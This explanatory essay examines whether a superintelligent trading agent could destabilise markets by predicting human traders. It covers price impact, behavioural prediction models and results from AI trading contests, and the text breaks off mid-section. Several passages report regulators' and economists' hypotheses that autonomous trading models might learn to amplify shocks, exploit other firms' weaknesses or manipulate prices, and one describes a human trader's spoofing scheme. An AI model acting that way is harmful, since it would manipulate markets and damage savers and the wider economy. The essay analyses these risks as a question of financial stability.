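# Could a superintelligent trading agent destabilise financial markets by anticipating and exploiting human behaviour?

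## What does the question ask, and how do prices come to move?

Financial markets are where people and firms trade shares, bonds, currencies and contracts based on them, now mostly electronically. The resulting prices affect what companies and governments pay to raise money and what a pension is worth. Software does much of the trading. Australia's markets regulator, ASIC (2025), estimates that algorithms account for about 85% of trading in the country's listed shares. For futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, it estimates 94% for those on the main share index and 46% for those on three-year government bonds. Much of this software does narrow jobs, such as splitting a pension fund's large order into small pieces so that it moves the price less.

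The question here concerns something far more capable. A superintelligent trading agent is a hypothetical automated trader that predicts and plans in markets far better than any person or firm. The worry is that such an agent would learn how people behave when they trade, push prices away from what assets are worth, and profit while markets or the wider economy suffer. That worry contains four separate claims:

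1. The agent can predict how people will trade, well enough to act on the prediction.
2. It can move prices, through its own orders or through the reactions they provoke.
3. It can earn more from moving prices than it costs to move them.
4. The harm lasts, and reaches people who had no part in the trading.

The full worry depends on all four of these claims, but someone can accept some and reject others. An agent that predicts panic perfectly might buy what panicked sellers are offering cheaply, which would steady the price. A badly built agent might crash a market while losing its owner a lot of money.

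It also matters whether there is one such agent or many. A single dominant agent would understand the people and weaker machines it trades against, but they would not understand it. The economist Markus Brunnermeier calls this asymmetric understanding. Several equally capable agents might compete away one another's profits, or they might all sell at the same moment because they interpret the same signals in the same way. Central banks have so far worried more about many similar agents than about one exceptional agent. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank was already simulating such herding in the spring, according to Insurance Journal's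 *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Evidence about many similar machines does not settle what one exceptional machine could do, or vice versa.

### How an order moves a price

Many exchanges use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. Here is a small, invented order book for a company's shares.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
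|---|---|---|
| £10.10 | | 400 |
| £10.05 | | 300 |
| £10.02 | | 200 |
| £10.01 | | 100 |
| £9.99 | 150 | |
| £9.98 | 250 | |
| £9.95 | 400 | |

Someone who wants a handful of shares pays £10.01 each, but someone who wants 500 at once cannot get them all at that price. The larger order takes the 100 shares offered at £10.01, the 200 at £10.02, and 200 of the 300 at £10.05. It costs £5,015, an average of £10.03 a share, and the cheapest remaining offer is now £10.05. The price has risen by four pence although nobody has learned anything new about the company. A price change caused by a trader's own orders is called price impact.

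Suppose the buyer then sells all 500 shares straight back into the same book. The first 150 fetch £9.99, the next 250 fetch £9.98 and the last 100 fetch £9.95, for a total of £4,988.50. The round trip has lost £26.50. Anyone with enough money can easily move a price, but moving it and then reversing the trade loses money unless somebody else steps in between. If the jump to £10.05 attracts buyers who take the last shares at that price and then bid £10.08 for 500 more, the trader can sell to them for £5,040 and make £25. People who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall are called positive-feedback traders. A manipulator who could predict when they will appear would have a great advantage, which connects the claim about prediction to the claim about profit.

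How far the price moves depends on liquidity, meaning how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity can vanish because traders may cancel standing offers at any moment. If the sellers at £10.02 and £10.05 withdrew, a buyer placing the same order for 500 shares would have to pay £10.10 each for 400 of them.

Real markets are more complicated than the table. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA*, reported Financial Conduct Authority figures showing that only 27% of the value of UK share trading went through central order books in October 2026. The regulator warned that splitting trading up in this way makes it harder for firms to judge how much liquidity there is. It would also make this harder for a machine.

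### Who trades, and why prices usually stay near value

Many of the standing offers in an order book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer to both buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker who buys at £9.99 and sells at £10.01 makes two pence on each pair of trades. High-frequency traders, whose computers enter and change orders faster than any person could, often work similarly. ASIC (2014) explains that they tend to trade on both sides for small price differences and do not look for underlying value.

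The market maker's main risk is dealing with an informed trader, someone who knows something about an asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. If a company is about to announce excellent results, an informed trader will buy at £10.01, and whoever sells at that price will lose out when the price rises. Other customers are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's value, such as a saver selling shares to pay for a new roof. A market maker usually cannot tell the two apart, so after a run of buying it makes sense to raise both quoted prices in case the buyers know something. Orders therefore move prices both by using up standing offers and by changing what other traders believe. A manipulator can try to exploit the second effect by trading as if they had information they lack.

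Short selling and leverage make price movements more consequential. In short selling, a trader borrows an asset, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. A trader who shorts a share at £10 and buys it back at £8 gains £2, less the cost of borrowing. Short sellers help bring down prices that are too high, but they also stand to gain from a crash. Leverage means holding assets with borrowed money. A fund with £100 of its own and £900 of loans can hold £1,000 of shares, and a 5% fall then costs it half of its own money. The lender may demand more collateral, which is known as a margin call, and a fund without spare cash then has to sell. If that selling pushes the price down and forces other borrowers to sell too, the result is a fire sale.

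The efficient market hypothesis, by contrast, holds that prices reflect all available information because many self-interested people compete to profit from any mistake. If this were strictly true, even a brilliant trader would find very few pricing mistakes to exploit. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) gave two reasons why markets are only roughly efficient. Traders miss or underweight some information, and they also work under constraints, such as loss limits or narrow mandates, that force them to buy or sell regardless of what the asset is worth.

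Traders need different skills to exploit those two imperfections. A value trader looks for information that isn't yet reflected in the price, and tends to push the price towards value. A flow-analysis trader, in Hall's terms, studies who will have to buy or sell next. If an asset is already cheap but a large fund is about to sell more of it, the flow-analysis trader sells too, and the price moves further from value. We therefore can't tell from intelligence alone whether a trading agent would steady a market. Much depends on which of these opportunities is more profitable.

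### Kinds of automated trader

The oldest and most common kind of trading program follows rules that people wrote, such as selling if the price falls below a set level or buying one share whenever a related one rises by a given amount. Its designers can read the rules but may not foresee how they will interact with everyone else's. Simple programs took part in the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

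A reinforcement learning trader finds its own rules by trial and error. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes a common version called Q-learning. The program keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation. It tries an action, observes the result and adjusts the entry. If new results get a weight of one tenth, and ignoring the value of later moves, an entry of 10 followed by a result of 4 becomes 9.4. The program experiments a good deal at first, then relies increasingly on the actions with the best entries. It can learn to manipulate a price, or to avoid doing so, without being told to. Its strategy depends on which actions happened to be profitable, and in a market that depends partly on what other programs are learning at the same time. Goldstein therefore argues that testing each algorithm by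 itself is not enough.

Larger versions replace the table with a neural network, a mathematical model with many adjustable connections. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, tested such traders in a simulated market where their orders moved the price, comparing them with an ideal trader who knew exactly how the market worked. The trained traders behaved broadly like the ideal one but fell measurably short in some conditions. A trader learning only from real market history would have less to practise on, because there is only one such history and a simulation can supply unlimited practice.

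The newest kind is an agent built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots. With access to news, company accounts and a brokerage account, it can work towards a goal in steps, deciding what to read and what to order. It has broad knowledge of how people write and reason, which a Q-learning program lacks, but it may have no experience of trading. Developers can also combine the kinds, for example by training a language model further with reinforcement learning. Hall understood in 2024 that firms were using neural networks to discover trading signals and then putting those signals into more traditional, predictable programs.

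Firms are still cautious about letting learning systems act alone. In the fourth industry survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. These figures come from an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report. The article also says that only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Small investors may be adopting autonomous trading sooner. *US lawmakers seek clarification on AI-driven trading* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that US brokerages already use AI agents to trade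 autonomously for retail customers, and that members of Congress have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission how it oversees them. Given firms' caution, the high Australian figures for algorithmic trading should not be read as a measure of how much trading learning systems do.

### Where the worry comes from

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, was among the first to treat this as a problem in AI safety. In a talk to AI researchers, *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016), he named three features that set algorithms apart from human traders: they are fast and precise, they act autonomously, and their methods are easy to copy across markets worldwide. He then imagined a program that looks for arbitrage, the profit from buying an asset in one market and selling it for more in another. The mildest version only searches for price gaps. A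 more aggressive version tries to widen them, and a still more aggressive one creates new gaps by inventing financial products or splitting up markets. The most extreme behaviour he listed was "malicious subversion of markets".

An agent could plausibly go from finding gaps to widening them, because people already have. Wellman's example was spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. He showed records from the UK Financial Conduct Authority of a trader named Coscia, who placed an order to buy 17 lots of a contract at 115.86 and then offered to sell 261 lots at slightly higher prices, which made it look as if sellers were crowding in. Someone sold him the 17 lots, and he cancelled all the sell orders within about 30 milliseconds. He then did the same in reverse and sold 17 lots at 115.88. The whole sequence took six tenths of a second.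 A person had designed this trick, and Wellman left open whether a program could learn it without help. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI*, he said he hoped that studying present-day agents would yield lessons to apply "when the superintelligence comes along".

Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, brought the argument to central banking in May 2024. He presented what he called an extended thought experiment about two neural networks. One of them, "Val", trades on value. It makes prices more accurate, so money flows to it and to programs like it, until the market depends on similar models that are highly leveraged and poorly able to absorb a surprise. Hall compared this to the hedge fund LTCM, whose Nobel-winning founders and many imitators pursued similar trades until the fund nearly collapsed in 1998.

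"Flo" trades on the behaviour of others, and is much closer than Val to the agent in this question. A sudden change in supply and demand hurts Val, but Flo may learn to benefit from it. Hall asked why Flo would not then try to make such changes larger or more likely. At the extreme, Flo would be "incentivised to amplify any external shock", and people might not notice this on an ordinary day. Hall said he was describing a possible future, not anything he saw in the market at the time. Human traders can have the same incentive, which is one reason rules against market abuse exist. Hall makes a good case that the motive could arise, but he leaves open how much money Flo would need to enlarge a shock and whether the gains would cover the cost.

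In April 2025 the committee itself adopted a version of the idea. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) said that more autonomous trading models might exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies in ways that trigger or amplify price movements. The models might also learn that "stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. The report carries more institutional weight than one member's speech, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since it draws on Hall's speech and gives no example of a model behaving this way. It also explains why autonomous trading is difficult. A model has to decide what to buy, when, how much and at what risk while others react, which takes far more good data than predicting a price, and such data are scarce in many markets. The Bank added that better risk management through AI could make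 fire sales less likely.

The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, has been similarly tentative. *Trading bots are evolving* (Butler) quotes an ESMA spokesperson who called AI bots manipulating markets for profit "a realistic concern" but had no specific information or statistics showing that it was already happening. By February 2026, ESMA was describing the use of AI in algorithmic trading as extended, and it gave national supervisors guidance on how to assess the new risks (ESMA, 2026).

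## How well can a machine anticipate human traders?

A machine can anticipate some trades because they come from habits that millions of people share, or from contracts and published rules. A rule can fix a trade's direction, size and date in advance, while a habit only changes how likely the trade is.

### Habits

One of the best-documented habits is the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Odean (1998), in *Are investors reluctant to realize their losses?*, found it in the records of 10,000 accounts at a large discount broker. A wish to rebalance their holdings did not seem to explain this pattern.

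Records from the Taiwan Stock Exchange provide more complete evidence because they identify every trader. In *Is the Aggregate Investor Reluctant to Realise Losses?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2007) analysed more than a billion trades by nearly four million traders over the five years to 1999. Investors were about twice as likely to sell a share if it was showing a gain than a loss, and 84% of them sold winners faster than losers. Companies and professional dealers also had this habit. Mutual funds and foreign investors did not, but they accounted for less than 5% of trading by value.

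A crowd of traders is much easier to predict than a single trader. Suppose someone owns one share that is up and one that is down, and is twice as likely to sell the winner. Even if we know they will sell exactly one, betting on the winner will be right only two times in three, and we still won't know when they will sell. But if 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of selling on a given day, about 100 will sell, and the total will usually fall within 20 of that. If a price rise doubles each person's chance, about 200 will sell. A machine could foresee that increase without knowing who will sell. These estimates only hold if people decide independently. A rumour that reaches all of them could make thousands sell at once.

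After a price rise, some holders sell to lock in a gain while other people buy because the price has risen, so a forecaster has to know which group will trade more. Simulating the traders might help it find out. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded with one another for 20 rounds, and prices rose above the asset's value and then fell back, as they often do in laboratory markets with people. But results vary between simulations. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reviews one study in which language models kept prices close to value, and another in which they showed limits to their rationality similar to people's. A forecaster whose simulated traders behave differently from real ones could make wrong predictions.

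Individual traders' habits are associated with large losses. In Taiwan, trading cost individuals as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year, according to Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*. Their losses came to 2.2% of the country's gross domestic product, while institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year. Virtually all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which trade immediately at a price someone else has offered. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2004) found, in *Do Individual Day Traders Make Money?*, that individuals who bought and sold the same share on the same day accounted for over 20% of trading volume. A market maker can profit from such customers by posting offers and waiting, without predicting what any of them will do next.

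### Trades that have to happen

Hall's flow-analysis trader, "Flo", looks for people who will soon have to buy or sell. Index funds, which promise to hold the same shares as a published index, are a simple example. When the index's compiler announces that a company will join next week, these funds have to buy its shares, usually as close as possible to the moment of the change. Anyone can estimate how much they will buy. If the funds own 10% of every company in the index, they will need about 10% of the new one.

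Stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a set level, are a little harder to anticipate. If a share trading at £10 falls to £9.50, an order set at £9.50 becomes a sale at the best price available. Other traders usually can't see these orders, but people tend to set them at round numbers or recent low points, so a machine could estimate many of the trigger prices.

Option dealers also trade mechanically. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a dealer has sold calls on 100,000 shares, and the value of each call currently changes by 50p for every £1 change in the share price. The dealer can cancel out this risk by holding 50,000 shares. If the share price rises and the 50p figure increases to 60p, the dealer has to buy another 10,000 shares. If the price falls, the dealer sells. This looks like positive-feedback trading, although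 the dealer has no opinion about the company. A dealer who has bought options does the opposite, selling after rises and buying after falls, which steadies the price. To exploit this hedging, a machine would therefore have to identify which kind of dealer dominated. Outsiders have to estimate dealers' positions.

Managers of ordinary investment funds have more freedom, but they are still surprisingly predictable. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, trained neural networks on the holdings of 1,706 actively managed US share funds from 1990 to 2023. Each network learned from 20 quarters of a fund's history and was tested on the next eight. It used data on the fund's past positions and cash flows, the companies it held, interest rates and the behaviour of similar funds. It predicted whether the manager would buy, sell or hold each share in the coming quarter, with any change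 of less than 1% counting as a hold. On average the networks were right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for a naive rule that always predicted the manager's most common action.

Managers who had served for a long time or ran several funds were easier to predict, while those with more of their own money in the fund were harder. The trades that the networks failed to predict also did better. Shares in which managers' trades were hardest to predict beat those in which they were easiest by about 4.2 percentage points a year. Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that these non-routine trades are "where genuine alpha lives", alpha being the return left after subtracting what the market and common investment styles would have earned. A machine can therefore more easily copy the less valuable part of a manager's work. That may not matter for a trader like Flo, since a large sale can push down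 a price whether or not the seller has a good reason for it.

In *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, the finance professor Jonathan Reuter (2025) argued that the direction of a manager's trade is only part of what one would want to know, and that its size and timing are harder to predict. He also asked whether money flowing in and out of funds explains some of the predictable trades. He had ChatGPT critique *Mimicking Finance*, and the critique raised the question of how much of the accuracy came from correctly predicting that a manager would do nothing. These are serious limits for anyone who wants to trade just ahead of a fund. A correct forecast of "sell" covers a whole quarter, which has more than 60 trading days.

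### Models trained on human choices

Psychologists have tested how well a model can predict human choices more generally. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Many of the tasks involved gambling, memory or learning a rule from examples. The researchers held back the data from a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability the new model, Centaur, gave to each choice those people made. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

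Their score is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically gave about a 64% chance to what the person did next, against 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on some unfamiliar tasks. In a gambling game with three options, a format missing from its training data, it scored 0.42, while a specialised model scored 0.98.

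*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur understood the situations or had only picked up patterns in people's answers. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to answer "J" every time. Following that order would have made Centaur predict human answers badly, but it still predicted them better than the specialised models did in all four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that it relied on superficial cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. However, it did predict better with the original instructions.

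In a more thorough test, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then blanked out what the participants had seen and how their choices had turned out, leaving the sequence of choices in place. This destroyed about three quarters of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. The models had evidently been using details of the situation, not just a shortcut based on past choices. This matters most to a trader when conditions change, because a pattern learned from past choices may then stop working.

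The same experiments suggest where extra intelligence would help. When Oh and Gobet tested their models on new people in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. Eight models of very different sizes scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and with suitable training a model with 0.6 billion adjustable connections could match one with 70 billion. People may be somewhat random, in which case no machine could predict them much better, though Oh and Gobet could not rule out that their training method caused the apparent limit. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, however, scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. A superintelligent agent might have little advantage in predicting routine behaviour and a much larger one in a crisis or a new kind of market, but this is an extrapolation from laboratory tasks.

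An off-the-shelf chatbot is not the ideal tool for predicting traders. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used data from more than 208,000 participants to compare language models before and after the training that turns them into useful assistants. That training made the models worse at predicting people, especially in newer generations. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely helped it predict that individual. A trading firm with enough records of what its customers or rivals had done would probably do better to train a model directly on those.

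### Guess two thirds of the average

Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers have to pick the faces other readers will like. Economists study this kind of reasoning with a game in which everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

Someone who expects the others to choose at random will assume an average of 50 and guess 33. Someone who expects the others to reason this way will guess 22, two thirds of 33, and another round gives 15. If everybody is perfectly rational, and knows that everybody else is too, the only stable answer is 0. People talk this way when they play. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) illustrates the first level of this reasoning with a transcript in which a player expects the others to choose "about 50–55"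 and proposes "something like 35".

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game in a classroom with groups of 15 to 18 people, who could win 20 German marks in each round. In the first round of the two-thirds version, nobody chose 0 and the average guess was 36.73, so the ideal guess was about 24.5.

| Reasoning about the others | Guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, or choosing the midpoint | 50 | 25.5 |
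| They choose at random | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| They guess 33.3 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| They guess 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| They are all perfectly rational | 0 | 24.5 |

The perfectly rational answer does almost as badly as an answer given without any reasoning. To win, a player has to judge how far the others will reason and then reason just a little further. Similarly, a trader who sees that a share is overpriced may be too early in selling today if everyone else will take another month to notice.

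More capable models are not necessarily better at anticipating people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that larger language models open with lower guesses in this game, and that beyond some size they reason towards the rational answer and away from what people do. A superintelligent agent with good data on people could presumably correct for this, but its opponents might also play differently if they knew they were playing against it. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people expect language models to play rationally, which in this game is a reason to guess lower.

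### Asymmetric understanding

Brunnermeier (2026) thinks AI could create asymmetric understanding, a deeper gap than the one between a good guesser and a bad one. He set out the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026. By his definition, you understand something, relative to a particular question, if learning more correct detail about how it works would not change your answer, and if that answer holds up under the changes in conditions that the question covers. Society understood aspirin in this sense long before research revealed how it works in 1971, because the discovery did not change how doctors prescribed it.

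Understanding is asymmetric when one side understands in this way how the other will respond, while the other side's best model of the first is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier's example is the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, but its value became clear later, and it helped AlphaGo win.

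AlphaGo had no secret information, because everyone watching could see the whole board. A trader who knows tomorrow's company results does have a secret, but anyone who learned it would immediately see why the trader was buying. Brunnermeier also distinguishes his idea from the levels of reasoning in the guessing game. The player who chooses 22 is one step ahead of the player who chooses 33, and can explain the step in a sentence because both think about the game in the same way. Experts, by contrast, did not at first have the concepts they needed to judge move 37.

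To meet the definition, a machine must understand people while they fail to understand it. If two machines cannot understand each other, neither has this advantage. People can also catch up, as Go commentators did once they worked out the logic of AlphaGo's move 37. A trading agent might therefore have to keep finding new strategies to stay ahead.

Central bankers could be easy to predict, since their speeches, minutes and past decisions are all available as training data. Saphir, reporting on the talk, summarised Brunnermeier's fear as machines predicting "with near certainty" what central bankers will do before the bankers themselves know. The results with Centaur and similar models fall well short of that. These models can predict people better than older methods, but their predictions get worse in unfamiliar situations, where Brunnermeier's definition is most demanding.

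Go is also a much easier place to gain this kind of advantage than a market, because its rules are fixed and a program can practise against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, overtook the original after three days of such practice without studying any human games. A trading agent cannot get that much practice against real people. Brunnermeier describes his policy ideas as speculative, and notes that people have local, private and recent knowledge that may be missing from a machine's training data. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, his reply at the symposium, Rajan asked whether AI would make any qualitative difference, given how complicated people and markets already are. Asymmetric understanding usefully describes what a superintelligent trader would have to achieve, but nobody has yet measured it in a market.

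### What limits the advantage

Some news is unforeseeable, and studying traders' habits won't reveal that an earthquake will hit a factory tomorrow. But a machine might still work out beforehand which traders would have to sell after a sudden loss, and act before they did.

Predictions can also be good enough to make money over many bets but too weak to support a single plan. A trader who makes 10,000 small, unrelated bets of equal size, each with a 51% chance of winning, will on average win 200 more bets than they lose. Random variation will usually change that margin by about 100, so an overall profit is very likely before costs. An attempt to push up one share's price and sell to trend followers can't average out its errors in this way, because it depends on particular people reacting at a particular time.

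A machine also has to anticipate rival machines. Suppose that the people in Nagel's game still average 36.73, but half the players are now machines that predict this perfectly and allow for one another's guesses. Each machine's guess, *x*, must be two thirds of the new average, or ⅔ × (½*x* + ½ × 36.73). That gives about 18.4, compared with 24.5 when there are hardly any machines. If nine players in ten are machines, they should each guess about 6.1. They then have to predict one another more than they have to predict people, and they have to share the prize.

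Suppose an index fund has to buy a stock on Friday. If only one trader knows this, he can buy on Thursday and sell to the fund at a profit. If many traders know, some will buy on Wednesday or earlier, and the price may finish rising before Friday. Traders can then no longer profit from the fund's order, even though they can still predict it perfectly.

A model of people may also be little help against rival machines. Binz and colleagues had Centaur simulate a participant who must predict another player's moves in four economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% when the other player was an artificial agent with matched statistics. Algorithms already do much of the trading in many markets, so an agent that understood only people would not understand many of the traders it faced.

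People also change their behaviour. Nagel's players repeated the game for four rounds, learning the results after each one, and their guesses fell. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. A relationship measured under one set of rules may break down when the rules change, because people adjust. Index funds can spread out their purchases, and investors can move or abandon their stop-loss orders. But markets rarely give feedback as clear as the results Nagel's players saw. Individual investors in Taiwan kept trading despite heavy losses as a group, and people who cannot tell how a machine is beating them will find it harder to adapt.

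Stock return patterns offer a rough measure of how quickly such opportunities fade. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 characteristics that earlier studies had linked to higher or lower share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original study would have earned 7.4% before publication and 4.2% afterwards. Some of the early decline probably reflects luck in the original results. The further decline after publication suggests that investors read the research and traded on it. A secretive agent would not publish its discoveries, but its trades would still move prices and might reveal them.

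Even so, competition cannot remove every profit from better information. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explained that if prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop reflecting new information. In their model, people keep paying for information until the extra profit only just covers the cost. If research costs £1 million a year and brings in £3 million, more people will do it. Their trading makes prices more accurate and reduces the gain until nobody else has a reason to start.

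Cheap AI research should therefore make prices more accurate and leave less profit for ordinary competitors. A superintelligent agent could still do well if it found information that others could not get, or if its costs were far below theirs. The Grossman–Stiglitz argument puts no upper limit on what such a trader could earn.

A superintelligent trading agent would still need noise traders. Without them, any offer to trade would be a sign that the other side knew something, and prices would reveal what informed traders knew. An agent that took too much from noise traders could drive them out. Brunnermeier expects that less sophisticated traders might leave, or move to separate venues that exclude AI. The agent would then have fewer people to exploit and less liquidity for its trades.

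## Do today's AI traders beat the market?

Anticipating people's trades is useful only if it leads to a profit after costs. Since late 2025, several groups have tested whether language models can make such a profit by giving them real or simulated money to trade. Most of the models have lost money or earned less than an index fund. The few that did well did not do so for long enough to rule out luck.

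### Trading contests

The start-up Nof1 runs the best-known contest, Alpha Arena. In its first season, which began on 18 October 2025 and lasted about 17 days, six language models each had $10,000 of real money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and similar figures for six cryptocurrencies, but no news, every two or three minutes and replied with a decision. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that allow highly leveraged bets on a price rising or falling. At one point Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an account worth about $10,260, bought contracts on $67,000 of bitcoin. The price rose by less than 3% and the position closed automatically, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account.

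Leverage magnifies losses as much as gains. Qwen3-Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek v3.1 with $10,489, according to balances from Nof1's founder reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 finished with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the six models lost almost 30% of their money.

Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money by 27 October. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated a trader who bought and sold the same assets at random with similar leverage. The random trader matched the best model's gain about 10% of the time. There were six contestants, and if six random traders each had a 10% chance of doing this well and their results were unrelated, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of them did.

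A stock season followed from 20 November to early December 2025, according to the dates in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares in four parallel contests, starting each contest with $10,000 per model. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the capital, as ThinkAdvisor reported in 2026. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in a contest where the models could see how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades there, compared with Qwen's 1,418. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, thinks language models are good at research but mistime their trades, trade the wrong amounts and trade too often.

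Currency trading produced a similar range of results. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports on ten models that each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded at live prices for six weeks, mainly in major currencies. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even. Claude Opus 4.6 made more than 1,000 trades and lost money. The models that did best in the school's earlier reasoning tests were not necessarily the best traders.

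The blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading contests between AI models, according to ThinkAdvisor. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. A single profitable model is weak evidence of skill. If ten models each had a 50% chance of making a profit, and their results were unrelated, at least one would make a profit in 1,023 out of 1,024 contests on average.

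### How long it takes to prove skill

Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio. This is the average yearly return above what cash pays, divided by the standard deviation of those returns, which measures how much they vary. A fund that beats cash by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

To see whether luck could explain such a record, we can divide the average return above cash by its standard error, which gives the t-statistic. Over *T* years, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √*T*, so:

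*t* ≈ Sharpe ratio × √*T*

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of at least 2 in absolute value, which luck alone would produce about one time in 20. A trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns to reach 2, because the t-statistic is the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years.

| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Time needed for a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
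| 0.25 | 64 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 6 | about 6 weeks |

A trader in a six-week trial would therefore need a Sharpe ratio of about 6, which is extraordinarily high. One of the more favourable trials did produce a ratio that high. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested several agent designs for two months in Agent Market Arena, a live trial covering two shares and two cryptocurrencies. An agent using GPT-4.1 had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla shares, which gives a t-statistic of about 2.6.

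But simply holding Tesla for those two months would have produced a Sharpe ratio of 6.00, a t-statistic of about 2.4 and a higher return, 46.9% against the agent's 40.8%. The agent's advantage was a steadier return, with a largest fall of 4.4% compared with 6.3%. It did better on the drug company BioMarin, gaining 3.8% while the share lost 6.9%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of GPT-4.1, however, the same agent made only 10.6% on Tesla and lost 13.9% on BioMarin. The trial had many combinations of agent, model and asset, so some were bound to look good. Its formula for returns also doesn't subtract trading costs.

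### Separating skill from a rising market

The Tesla result shows why a test of skill should measure alpha, not the whole return. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) does this with the rta-bench-1 benchmark, which replays three periods in the US stock market: the rally from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, a model receives data on 56 large companies and can change its portfolio of up to ten of them.

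Replays can easily give an agent information before it would have been available. If a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, a test that files news by date may let the agent buy at the 16:00 price. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that bought a share after good company news and sold it short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade with news filed by date, but lost 0.07% a trade when it could use each headline only after publication and had to trade at the next opening price.

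In rta-bench-1, agents see only headlines from before the close, and their orders go through the next morning. The software checks for leaks by replaying each model's answers on copies of the market in which all prices and headlines after a chosen day are random. If the random data changes anything the agent saw up to that day, later information has leaked.

A model can also remember the period from its training. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, it named the direction correctly 75% of the time. The benchmark therefore runs each period twice, once with real names and once with disguised names and dates. These are the average returns with disguised names:

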